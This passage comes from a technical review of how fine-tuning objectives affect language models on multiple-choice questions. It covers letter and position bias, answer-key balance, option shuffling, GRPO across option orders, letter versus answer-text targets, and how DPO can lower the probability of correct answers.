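Xue and colleagues also tried a much simpler method with the 7B model: adding one copy of every training question with its options in a random order. This takes about as much computation as adding one negative example per question. The bias score was 2.7 with either method. Accuracy was 54.3% with shuffled copies and 55.0% with negative examples, and most of that gap comes from the humanities questions (51.1% and 53.1%). In science and mathematics, bias was lower with shuffled copies (2.0) than with negative examples (3.7).

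Shuffling does not outperform the paper's method, as the paper concludes, but it does equally well on letter bias, the problem the method was meant to solve. It also needs no new loss, no limit λ and no wrong pairings. A developer who mainly wants less letter bias has little reason to start with the more complicated option.

The team also used DPO, which trained the models on pairs of the same right and wrong targets. Compared with letter training, the bias was lower in the 7B model, at 5.0, and higher in the 13B, at 4.9. Accuracies were 54.5% and 58.4%. Agreement was 77.5% and 78.2%, lower than with letter training in both models. The team argues that a method based on pairs loses information about the size of the gap between the two targets, while their own method pushes the wrong target's score towards a fixed low value. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately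 from the other differences between the two methods.

### Is the answer key to blame?

Xue and colleagues conclude that bias after fine-tuning comes mainly from the training data. Part of their evidence is that the bias is smaller on CommonsenseQA, which has a balanced answer key. In the MMLU training key, A is correct least often (22.2%) and C most often (26.9%).

If the models had learned these shares, they would avoid A and favour C. The letter-trained 7B model did the opposite with A, gaining 11.1 points when every correct answer was there. These are the letters under which each copy scored highest:

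| Training | Best letter, 7B | Best letter, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | A | B |
| Letter plus text | C | D |
| Letter plus text, reweighted | D | C |
| Letter plus text, negative examples | D | C |

All eight copies learned from the same MMLU questions and answer key, yet the table shows each letter being preferred by at least one copy. The key therefore can't be the main reason a model prefers a particular letter. The starting model, the loss and perhaps chance in the training run seem to matter more.

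Difficulty is a better explanation for the gap between the two benchmarks. The models answered about 80% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly but only 54% to 60% of the MMLU questions, so they had many more chances on MMLU to default to a preferred letter. Dividing the bias score by the percentage of wrong answers adjusts for this. For the letter-trained 7B model, this gives 0.17 on MMLU and 0.06 on CommonsenseQA, so some difference remains. For the 13B model, it gives 0.09 on MMLU and 0.15 on CommonsenseQA, so the balanced benchmark, CommonsenseQA, has the larger bias relative to its errors.

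The subject groups within MMLU make a cleaner comparison, because the same trained model answered them all. The letter-trained 13B model had these scores:

| MMLU group | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 46.9% | 6.2 |
| Humanities | 55.0% | 5.6 |
| Other subjects | 65.5% | 3.5 |
| Social science | 68.1% | 1.9 |

The bias falls steadily as accuracy rises, with no change in the training data. The pattern is less regular in the 7B model, where science and mathematics again have the largest bias (10.3) but the humanities have the smallest (6.2).

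An experiment by Xue and colleagues also supports the training-data explanation. They took a random twenty-fourth of the MMLU training questions, about 4,200, and trained on each with its answer options in all 24 orders. They report a large drop in bias. This method balances the answer key exactly, but it also shows the model the same answer under every letter, which should teach symbol binding and make it useless to memorise a letter for a question. Isolating the effect of the answer key would require training on the same questions in one order each, with a balanced key in one run and an uneven key in another.

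### Is weak symbol binding to blame?

The paper's central hypothesis is that models show selection bias because they link letters to texts poorly. As evidence, it compares letter training with letter-plus-text training for both models on MMLU, each of its four subject groups, and CommonsenseQA. In 11 of these 12 comparisons, the version with higher agreement had less bias.

Both scores measure how the order of the options affects the answer, so they would tend to move together whatever the cause. A model that links every letter to its text perfectly but tends to pick the first option would also have low agreement. The scores also don't always move together. In the 7B model, reweighting lowered the bias from 4.7 to 3.0, but agreement fell slightly too. In the later test by Zheng and colleagues, training with negative examples cut the RStd of Llama-3.1-8B on TinyMMLU from 3.3 to 1.8 points,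 while agreement stayed at 69%. The model's preference for particular letters had shrunk, but reordering the options changed its answers as often as before.

Xue and colleagues also offer a proof that higher agreement means lower bias. The proof uses a single question in four orders, with the correct answer under a different letter each time. If the model is right in the original order and in three of the four others, its accuracy on this question drops from 100% to 75%. Its bias is then 25% and its agreement is 75%, which add up to 100%.

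This works only if the answer in the original order is also the model's most frequent answer. According to the paper, this holds with a probability equal to the agreement, about 80% on MMLU. When the model's most frequent answer is wrong, the proof also requires all the model's wrong answers to be the same option.

A bigger problem arises in going from one question to a whole exam. The published bias score averages accuracy over all questions before taking the differences, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If bias and agreement added up to 100%, an agreement of 80% would mean a bias of 20 points, but the measured scores are between 2.7 and 7.7. Weak symbol binding may well contribute to the bias in these models, but neither the proof nor the comparison establishes it as the main cause.

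### Answer keys written by models

MMLU's slightly uneven key gives a model very little reason to prefer a letter, but developers increasingly use language models to write questions, and these can have much less balanced keys. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write about 1,000 questions each on five school subjects and recorded where they put the correct answers. The placement was significantly uneven in all ten:

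| Model | Correct answers placed under A |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% |

Gemini models favoured B and C for the correct answer, and nearly all the models used D too rarely. Removing the letters made the imbalance worse. Nine of the ten models put the correct answer first more often than before, and DeepSeek's reasoning model went from 28.5% to 55.2%. Tang and colleagues could also predict the correct answer's position better than chance from a model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written any options.

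With an answer key like the one from Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained on letters could noticeably lower its loss by favouring A. If the other three letters split the remaining answers equally, a model that ignored the questions and learned only how often each letter appears in the key would have a loss of 1.26 nats, compared with 1.39 for guessing evenly. That reduction is about 50 times what is possible with the MMLU key.

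Asking the model to balance its answers spread them more evenly across the letters, especially in models that reason before answering, but smaller models still had difficulty. A developer can solve the problem more reliably by shuffling the options afterwards with a program. Checking the balance within each subject also helps, since most of the ten models clearly tended to put mathematics answers under A. A collection of questions could look balanced overall and still teach a model to favor one letter in mathematics and another in history.

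Balancing seems to help accuracy too. Wang's (2024) MIT thesis, *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, reports that enlarging and balancing the fine-tuning data both improved test accuracy, and that models did best when the training and test data had the same distribution. The last result calls for caution, because a model that has learned an answer key favoring certain letters will score better on a test whose key favors the same letters.

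### Training on several orders of the same question

Ordinary shuffling treats each ordering of a question's options as a separate example, so the loss doesn't compare the model's answers across orderings, even when one is correct and another is incorrect. Two recent methods add this comparison.

Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, do this without an answer key. They ask the same question with its options in many orders and penalise changes in the probability of each option's text. If "carbon dioxide" gets 0.6 in one order and 0.2 in another, training pulls the two together. A model could make this penalty zero by giving every option 0.25 in every order, so the loss also includes a term that discourages even probabilities. The penalty would also be zero for a model that gave "oxygen" 0.9 in every order, so the method rewards consistent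 answers whether or not they are correct.

They tested it on three models with about 3 billion weights each and on four benchmarks. On average, the variance across option orders fell by 59%, and the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed fell by about half. Some cases improved much less. Phi-2's answers on ARC still changed for 62% of the questions, compared with 63% before. Yet after training on ARC, the same model supposedly showed a 76% fall in such changes on the other benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with its result on ARC itself.

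Another measure, the mismatch between how often the model chooses each letter and how often that letter is correct, worsened by 93% on average. Guda and colleagues suggest that more even confidence may have moved the models away from how often each letter is correct in the datasets. Percentages can exaggerate such changes when the starting value is close to zero, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single measure of bias.

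The method from Zheng and colleagues uses the answer key. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training encourages those that score above the group's average. Each question appears with its options in five orders (the four rotations and one reversal), and the model writes eight answers for each order. The method compares each answer with all 40 written for the question, whereas standard GRPO would compare it only with those for the same order.

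If a model always answers A, all eight of its answers are right when carbon dioxide is listed first, and all eight are wrong in each of the other four orders. Within each order, every answer scores the same as the average, so standard GRPO gives no training signal. If the average is instead taken over all 40 answers, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, it is −0.6. The eight right answers score above that average and the 32 wrong ones below it, so training can reinforce the right answers and discourage the wrong ones.

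The method also gives each answer +1 if it matches the most common answer text among the 40, and −1 if not. In the same extreme case, this can reward a wrong answer. The five orders put hydrogen first twice and every other gas once, so hydrogen is the most common answer. It then scores −1 + 1 = 0, the same as carbon dioxide at +1 − 1 = 0. The consistency bonus helps only if the model already tends towards the right answer.

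The main results compare the trained models with untrained ones that answered without reasoning first, which makes the gains look larger. This table shows agreement for Llama-3.1-8B when it reasons before answering, both before and after training:

| Training | GPQA | ARC, harder part | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 84.2% | 74.3% |
| GRPO, each order on its own | 55.6% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
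| GRPO, orders compared, with consistency bonus | 57.2% | 92.9% | 81.9% |

Treating the orders as separate examples accounts for most of the gain on ARC and about half of it on the other two benchmarks. The trained model was also more consistent when it had to give a letter straight away. On TinyMMLU, its consistency rose from 68.9% to 77.9% and its accuracy from 54.2% to 66.5%. Llama-3.1-8B had changed its answers to the training questions when the options were reordered, which probably made those questions especially useful for improving consistency.

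### What shuffling leaves in place

In all these experiments the answer texts change places, but the letters normally stay in alphabetical order, so A is always first and D always last. Such training can't teach a model to treat letter and position separately. Zheng and colleagues tested their trained Llama-3.1-8B with the letters out of order. On the harder part of ARC, accuracy fell from 89.3% in the usual format to 80.7% when only the letters moved, and to 80.9% when the options changed places and kept their original letters. They don't report the same test before training, so training may have left an existing weakness unchanged.

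Position bias also remained after training when the model judged which of two replies was better. On JudgeBench, a set of such comparisons, the trained model made the same choice 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed, but 45.5% of the time when the replies swapped places and kept their labels.

Some questions need editing before their options can be shuffled. If an option reads "both A and B", moving the other options changes its meaning and may make the answer key wrong. A program that shuffles thousands of questions has to find these first, or the model will be trained on wrong answers.

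Shuffling also doesn't affect clues inside the options. A model that answers the gas question by picking the only compound will choose carbon dioxide in all 24 orders, so it will have perfect agreement and a bias score of zero.

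## Which training target gives the higher accuracy?

Which target gives the higher accuracy depends on the test. Sood and Savelka trained some models on the letter of the correct answer and others on its text. The letter-trained models scored much higher when each model was tested in the format it was trained on. When both groups were given a cloze test, which hides the options, the text-trained models scored higher every time.

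### Three objectives on the same questions

Sood and Savelka used four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each combination of benchmark and training objective. There were three objectives. In letter training, the options are visible to the model. In correct-text training, the options are hidden and the only target is the text of the right answer. In scoring-head training, an added layer scores each option's text.

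All copies used LoRA and made two passes through the benchmark's own training questions. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. With 64 questions per update, the amount of training varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Options | Training questions | Test questions | Updates, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 39,905 | 10,042 | 1,250 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 40,398 | 1,767 | 1,260 |
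| PIQA | 2 | 16,113 | 1,838 | 500 |
| SciQ | 4 | 11,679 | 1,000 | 365 |
| ARC, harder part | 4 | 1,119 | 1,172 | 35 |

These are the accuracies in per cent for the smallest and largest models, each tested in its own format. For correct-text training, that format is a cloze test with a correction for answer length:

| Benchmark | Scoring head, 0.6B | Letter, 0.6B | Correct text, 0.6B | Scoring head, 8B | Letter, 8B | Correct text, 8B |
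|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 81.0 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.2 |
| WinoGrande | 70.8 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| PIQA | 77.8 | 74.7 | 71.9 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 82.1 |
| SciQ | 90.7 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| ARC, harder part | 63.6 | 64.0 | 42.8 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 68.8 |

In the 0.6B model, the scoring head beat letter training by 2 to 3 points on four of the five benchmarks, and all four differences were statistically significant. In the 1.7B model, the gains on the same four benchmarks ranged from 0.7 to 2.5 points, and only those on HellaSwag and PIQA were significant, although the paper's abstract claims an advantage similar to that in the 0.6B model. None of the differences at 4B or 8B was significant.

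That doesn't prove the two methods are equally good in larger models. Letter training was ahead on ARC at every size, by 1.4 points at both 4B and 8B. On 1,172 test questions, 1.4 points is about 16 answers, which is hard to tell from chance. The significance test accounts only for the choice of test questions. Repeating the training could also change the results, and the tables give only one result for each combination.

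Sood and Savelka suggest that small models benefit from comparing the candidate texts directly, while larger ones can already match a text to its letter. The scores before fine-tuning fit this explanation. With letters, the 0.6B model scored 25.6% on HellaSwag and 27.6% on ARC, close to guessing, while the 8B model scored 80.1% and 90.0%. The small model therefore had to learn both the task and how to use letters.

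But ARC doesn't fit this explanation well. It has by far the fewest training questions, so the 0.6B model had the least opportunity to learn to use letters there, yet letter training did as well as the scoring head. Perhaps 35 updates were also too few for the new layer, which starts untrained.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

Correct-text training was less accurate than letter training and the scoring head. On HellaSwag, the 1.7B model scored 66.8% after correct-text training, 89.3% after letter training and 90.8% with the scoring head. Across all benchmarks and model sizes, correct-text training trailed letter training by between 0.8 points (SciQ, 1.7B) and 25.7 points (ARC, 4B).

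Sood and Savelka attribute this gap to the missing distractors, since correct-text training gives the model no direct reason to rank a wrong answer below the right one. That may explain part of the gap, but the scores also come from different tests. Before any fine-tuning, the 8B model scored 90.0% on ARC with letters and 55.1% on a cloze test without a length correction. Letter training then added 2.4 points to the lettered score, while correct-text training added more, 9.4 points, to the cloze score. Most of the 8B model's gap on ARC therefore existed before training.

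On HellaSwag, by contrast, letter training raised the 8B model's lettered score by 15.4 points, while correct-text training raised its uncorrected cloze score by 6.4. For the 0.6B model, the gains were 52.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. Some of the smaller model's gain from letter training must come from learning to use letters at all, but that can't explain much of the 8B model's gain, since the 8B model already used letters well.

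One possible explanation is that the models learned to recognise the style of HellaSwag's false endings, which a language model wrote. During letter training and scoring-head training, the models read nearly 120,000 false endings and learned to reject them, whereas correct-text training includes none. Sood and Savelka report that their fine-tuned 1.7B model beats the published HellaSwag and PIQA scores of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights that was not fine-tuned on either benchmark. The HellaSwag result would be less surprising if a small model could learn to answer many of the questions from the style of the endings. Training the scoring head on the endings without their scenes would test this, but Sood and Savelka report no such experiment.

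The cloze scores also depend heavily on how the tester corrects for length. On HellaSwag, the 1.7B model trained on correct text scored 66.8% when each log-probability was divided by the number of characters, and 50.1% with no correction. The paper includes no prior-corrected scores, which were the best for most models on the harder part of ARC in tests by Gu and colleagues. The results above may therefore underrate correct-text training on that part.

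### The ranking reverses on a cloze test

Sood and Savelka also gave the letter-trained models the cloze test. These are the results for the 4B model, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Letter training, lettered test | Letter training, cloze test | Correct-text training, cloze test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 93.9 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| WinoGrande | 87.2 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| PIQA | 89.4 | 76.9 | 80.0 |
| SciQ | 95.1 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
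| ARC, harder part | 89.7 | 56.3 | 64.0 |

Correct-text training gives higher accuracy on the cloze test in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model size. The margin ranges from 0.8 points for the 0.6B model on WinoGrande to 12.6 points for the 1.7B model on ARC.

Accuracy after scoring-head training also depends on the test format. The 1.7B model's HellaSwag score fell from 90.8% to 59.2% when the test compared word probabilities instead of using the new layer. Training had adjusted the model's internal states to suit that layer, and the loss did not require them to stay useful for predicting words. Sood and Savelka conclude that the objective and the test format are tightly coupled, so testing a fine-tuned model in another format can greatly understate what it has learned.

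However, a large gap between formats can appear without any training. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests of a single set of weights on MMLU. Three compatible set-ups gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. Reading the answer letter from the first position after a chat prompt gave 21.1%, worse than guessing.

Sood and Savelka don't report how the models trained on correct text perform on a lettered test. The 8B model could answer 90% of the ARC questions with letters before it was fine-tuned, and correct-text training might have preserved or improved that ability. Without this result, we can't tell whether letter training has any advantage over correct-text training for a large model that will take lettered tests.

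The appendix also reports text scores for the letter-trained models, apparently from their usual prompt with the options visible. The 4B model scored 91.3% on HellaSwag this way, close to the 93.9% it scored with letters and far above the 68.3% it scored with the options hidden. If the scored text didn't include the letter, which is unclear from the paper, most of the loss on the cloze test comes from removing the list of options and the chat prompt, and little from scoring words instead of a letter. There are exceptions, such as the 1.7B model on PIQA, which fell from 82.6% to 58.2% even with the options apparently visible.

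### Did letter training improve the text scores at all?

The drop from 93.9% to 68.3% might suggest that letter training damaged the model's ability to judge answer texts. To check this, one needs the cloze score before fine-tuning. Sood and Savelka report it for three of the four sizes, using the log-probability of the whole sequence with no length correction. The table compares it with the same uncorrected score after each kind of training, and shows the change in percentage points:

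| Benchmark | Letter, 0.6B | Letter, 1.7B | Letter, 8B | Correct text, 0.6B | Correct text, 1.7B | Correct text, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +4.5 | +5.5 | +6.4 |
| WinoGrande | +1.6 | +6.3 | +4.4 | +1.6 | +9.2 | +6.6 |
| PIQA | 0.0 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +4.5 | +5.3 |
| SciQ | +8.6 | +1.6 | +1.9 | +17.0 | +9.6 | +4.5 |
| ARC, harder part | +2.6 | −0.3 | +1.5 | +7.6 | +11.7 | +9.4 |

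Letter training raised the cloze score in 13 of the 15 cases, with an average gain of 2.1 points over all 15. Correct-text training raised it in all 15, by an average of 7.2 points. Several of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since four of the five test sets have fewer than 2,000 questions.

On HellaSwag, little of the 0.6B model's improvement from letter training carried over to cloze scoring, which tests whether the model gives the true ending the highest probability without seeing a list of options. Letter training raised the model's lettered score from 25.6% to 78.5%, but its cloze score only from 36.3% to 36.5%.

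On SciQ, however, letter training raised the 0.6B model's cloze score from 67.6% to 76.2%, about half the gain from correct-text training. The only training target was a letter, so letter training can also change the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer.

### Which difference between the objectives matters?

These results don't isolate the effect of training on letters instead of text, because the target, the visible options, the contrast with wrong answers and the prompt format all change together. Only letter training uses a chat format. A letter-trained model might do better on lettered questions because it practised reading lists of options, in which case a model trained to copy the right text from the same list might do just as well.

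Scoring-head training is closer to correct-text training, and mainly adds the contrast with wrong answers. On HellaSwag, the 1.7B models trained in these two ways differ by 24 points when each is tested in its own format. The different methods of reading the answer contribute to that gap. When both models are scored by word probabilities, correct-text training is 7.6 points ahead. On WinoGrande, however, the scoring-head models did better at all four sizes even on uncorrected word probabilities, so contrast with wrong answers may help there however the answer is read.

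Sood and Savelka say that only the objective varied between their conditions, but the appendix lists other, smaller differences. Scoring-head training increased the learning rate more gradually at the start and omitted dropout, which randomly switches off part of the input during training. These differences probably matter less than the list of options, but they could contribute to a gain as small as 2 or 3 points.

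Xue and colleagues came closer to changing only the target, but both of their versions put the letter first. The small differences in accuracy they found are therefore weak evidence about training on text without a letter.

### What happens when only the visible options change

Panchal (2026) varied what the model reads while keeping the training objective the same. Panchal (2026), in *FunDM*, left the weights of Qwen3-8B frozen and trained small scoring layers on its internal states, using about 36,000 science and medical questions. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The best of the three layers had these accuracies:

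| What the model reads when scoring an option | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and option separately | 16.3% |
| Question and one option together | 36.9% |
| Question and the full list of options | 32.7% |

Reading the option together with the question more than doubled accuracy, but adding the other options lowered it by about 4 points. The other two layers showed the same pattern. This suggests that showing a model all the options doesn't necessarily help it choose.

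The test puts the full list at a disadvantage because the model reads from left to right, so its internal state at the end of option A can't include anything about option B. The full list still did worse when one of the added layers let the options exchange information afterwards, but the frozen model could not adapt to this way of reading answers. Without any added layer, the model's own letter probabilities scored 45.1% with the list visible. For a model that already handles letters well, it can be hard to improve on the existing output layer.

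In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model itself, a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights, on 115,366 examples of classification, question answering and similar tasks. (This is a different team from the one that measured position bias in recent models.) They then tested it on decisions software agents make, such as which tool to use.

One version answered with a letter. Another used a pointer head, which scores each option by comparing the model's state at the end of that option with its state at the point where it has to answer. The team trained the pointer head with the whole list visible and also with one option visible at a time:

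| Decision | Letter, list visible | Pointer head, list visible | Pointer head, one option at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool (MetaTool) | 85.2% | 82.7% | 73.4% |
| Choosing a function (BFCL) | 93.4% | 60.8% | 89.0% |
| Choosing a web page element, up to 16 options (Mind2Web) | 26.3% | 22.9% | 21.2% |
| Choosing a web page element, up to 64 options (Mind2Web) | 8.5% | 15.3% | 13.0% |
| Choosing among other actions (Open-Jev) | 40.2% | 41.6% | 60.4% |

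The first two columns of scores differ in how the model gives its answer, and the last two differ mainly in whether it sees the whole list. Neither difference has a consistent effect on accuracy. Answering with letters scores 33 points higher than the pointer head for choosing a function, but lower when a web page offers up to 64 elements. Showing the list makes the pointer head more accurate at choosing tools but much less accurate on functions and on Open-Jev.

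Li and colleagues suggest that the low letter score on Open-Jev comes partly from sensitivity to the positions of the options. The pointer head uses no letters but scores almost as low when the list is visible, so the low scores seem to come more from reading the options together than from answering with a letter.

A model that scores each option alone also can't reliably answer some questions. Li and colleagues give the example of choosing the tool with the median fee. If the fees are 10, 20 and 30, the answer is 20, but if 5 replaces 30, the answer is 10. The model gives each fee the same score in both cases, so it can't rank 20 above 10 in the first and below it in the second. The same limit applies to the scoring head and to cloze tests, and it affects exam questions that ask for the closest or the largest option. It doesn't affect the gas question, because carbon dioxide is correct whatever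 the other options are.

### How far the gains extend

Sood and Savelka tested each model on the benchmark it was trained on. Broader training can produce much smaller gains. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models to choose an option by its number, with the whole list visible. They trained the models on a mixture of reasoning, long-document and intent-classification data and tested them on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.9% for the 4B model and from 57.9% to 59.1% for the 0.6B model.

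The gains were much larger on Banking77, in which the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The 0.6B model rose from 22.2% to 60.5%, and the 4B model from 69.0% to 75.2%. The training mixture included data of the same kind. On MMLU-Pro, both models lost between 1 and 2 points.

A number works much like a letter here, since it has no meaning apart from the option it labels. The results suggest that training on such labels can teach a particular task well without making a model much better at multiple-choice questions in general. Li and Wagle didn't train a version on answer text, so the results can't show whether that would have worked better.

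### An older experiment with far less data

An experiment from 2023 seems to favour answer text by an enormous margin. *Meta-training with Demonstration Retrieval for Efficient Few-shot Learning* (2023) used BART-large, an older model with about 440 million weights, and fine-tuned it on only 16 questions from QASC. This science benchmark has eight options per question, and the prompt also contained two sentences with relevant facts. The prompt had separate fields for the question and the context. The scores are F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one:

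| Where the options appear | Target | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question field | Letter | 15.6 |
| Question field | Answer text | 39.4 |
| Context field | Answer text | 82.6 |
| Nowhere | Answer text | 49.8 |

With the options in the question field, training on answer text gave accuracy 24 points higher than training on letters. Moving the options to the context field, while still training on answer text, added another 43 points. The full 67-point gap, from 15.6 to 82.6, therefore combines the effects of the target and the layout. There was no run with letters and the options in the context field, so it is unknown how well letter training would have done there.

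Even the matched comparison somewhat favours text. A wrong text answer gets partial F1 credit if it shares words with the right one, but a wrong letter gets none. Guessing among eight letters would be right 12.5% of the time, so after 16 examples the model had learned almost nothing about using letters. BART was also originally trained to restore missing stretches of text, which is closer to writing out an answer than to choosing a label.

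The result is mainly of historical interest, since newer models can learn to use answer letters from fairly small training sets. Qwen3-0.6B is not much larger than BART-large, and it too scored close to chance on ARC before fine-tuning. After letter training on 1,119 questions, it answered 64.0% correctly.

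## What happens when preference training also pushes wrong answers down?

Preference training can widen the gap between a right and a wrong answer while making both less probable. This can happen in direct preference optimisation (DPO) because the loss depends only on how that gap changes. The consequences differ between answer letters and answer texts.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one preference pair as:

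> DPO loss = −log σ(m)
>
> m = β × [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))]

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- p is the probability from the model in training, and p_ref is the probability from the reference model, usually a frozen copy made before DPO. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become.
- m is the margin. It grows when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.
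- β controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a larger β, a smaller change in probability produces the same margin. A common value is 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

Before the first step, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, even if the model already ranks the two answers correctly. Each step then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight β × σ(−m), where m is the margin. The weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model's output can degenerate without this weight.

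### "B" over "D"

Suppose again that the model gives A 0.40, B 0.35, C 0.15 and D 0.10 on the lettered gas question. This table shows the push on each letter's logit at the start of training, with β at 0.1. Positive numbers raise the logit:

| Letter | Ordinary letter loss | DPO, B over D | DPO, B over each wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | 0 | −0.05 |
| B | +0.65 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| C | −0.15 | 0 | −0.05 |
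| D | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The overall size of the pushes matters little, because the developer can change the step size. How they are distributed across the letters matters more. The pair "B" over "D" doesn't push on A, even though A is the answer the model would give. Using all three pairs pushes A down, but no harder than D, whereas the ordinary letter loss pushes A down harder than any other letter.

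In the next question, D may be right and B wrong. Making B more likely after every prompt then lowers the loss on one pair but raises it at least as much on the other. If the answer key is balanced, the model can lower its average loss only by making the letter beside the right text more likely. To do that, it needs symbol binding and either knowledge or a clue in the options.

An uneven key leaves a net push towards some letters. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive where perfect DPO training would end when raters disagree about a pair:

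> final odds = reference odds × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

The odds are the probability of the first answer divided by the probability of the second, and α is the share of raters who prefer the first. The same math applies to a model that ignores the questions and learns only how often each letter is correct, except that the answer key replaces the raters.

In the MMLU training key, C is correct 1.21 times as often as A. If a model can't answer the questions, supervised letter training would bring its odds of C against A to 1.21, while DPO with β at 0.1 would multiply its reference odds by 1.21 to the tenth power, or about 6.7. In the key that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, A was correct 47.9% of the time. If the other three letters were equally common, DPO would multiply the odds of A against each of them by about 25,000. Real training stops long before shifts this large, and a model that can answer the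 questions gains more from their content than from letter frequencies. Still, a balanced key seems even more important for DPO than for supervised training.

With a balanced key, the formula multiplies the reference odds by 1, so DPO doesn't push the model to drop a letter preference it already has. Supervised letter training does, though only weakly. This may be one reason DPO didn't consistently reduce letter bias when Xue and colleagues tried it. Supervised training on the preferred answers before DPO should help. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this step when no fine-tuned reference model is available.

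### "Carbon dioxide" over "hydrogen"

In the earlier example with the options hidden, the model gave "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.45 and "hydrogen" 0.02. At the first word, DPO pushes "carbon" up and "hydrogen" down by the same amount. It doesn't push on "oxygen", the most probable wrong answer at 0.20. The word "dioxide" has no counterpart in the rejected answer, so it gets a small upward push, as in ordinary text training.

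The easiest way to lower this loss is to make "hydrogen" even less likely, although the model would hardly ever have given that answer. Cutting its probability from 0.02 to 0.002 adds 0.23 to the margin and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.58. Raising "carbon dioxide" from 0.45 to nearly 1 would add only 0.08 to the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) identifies this imbalance as a general fault of the loss.

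Other correct wordings do slightly better under DPO than under supervised text training, which pushes "CO2" down as a rival to "carbon dioxide". The DPO pair doesn't directly push "CO2" down, but it doesn't raise it either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no mechanism for promoting a good answer that is missing from the comparisons.

Text pairs are also less repetitive than letter pairs. "Hydrogen" may be the right answer to a question about the lightest element and a wrong answer to another question, but most answer texts don't switch between right and wrong across questions as letters do.

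### "Carbon dioxide" over "carbon monoxide"

A harder distractor creates a different problem. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the margin as a sum over the tokens of each answer. If both answers begin with "carbon", that word adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out. Only "dioxide" and "monoxide" affect the loss:

| Text | Probability in the reference model | Probability after training |
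|---|---|---|
| "carbon" | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "dioxide" after "carbon" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "monoxide" after "carbon" | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| "carbon dioxide" | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| "carbon monoxide" | 0.03 | 0.002 |

The margin is 0.1 × [log (0.19 / 0.45) − log (0.002 / 0.03)], or 0.18, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61, even though the right answer, "carbon", is now less than half as probable as before. The loss would be the same if the probability of "carbon" were 0.50 or 0.01, provided the rejected answer's probability changed by the same factor. The probability lost by both answers could all have gone to "oxygen". In supervised text training, the fall in "carbon" would have increased the loss sharply.

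*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, which it calls preferred-token erosion, in structured records, where the preferred and rejected versions may differ in a single label.

### Where the probability goes

The loss permits the right answer to become less probable, but doesn't explain why it would. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and produced it with one prompt and one-token answers, the closest published analogue to letter pairs. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred answers, each model had DPO training on a single pair. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

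| Model | Pair | Preferred answer before DPO | Preferred answer at its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Some of the probability went to variants of the preferred answer, such as "Yes" with a space in front, and some went to the opposite answer. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more probable.

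Razin and colleagues trace this to how a model computes logits. Each token has its own vector, and its logit measures how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. A training step that favors "B" over "D" moves the state in the direction of B's vector minus D's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way, and if that logit rises more than B's, "B" can lose probability.

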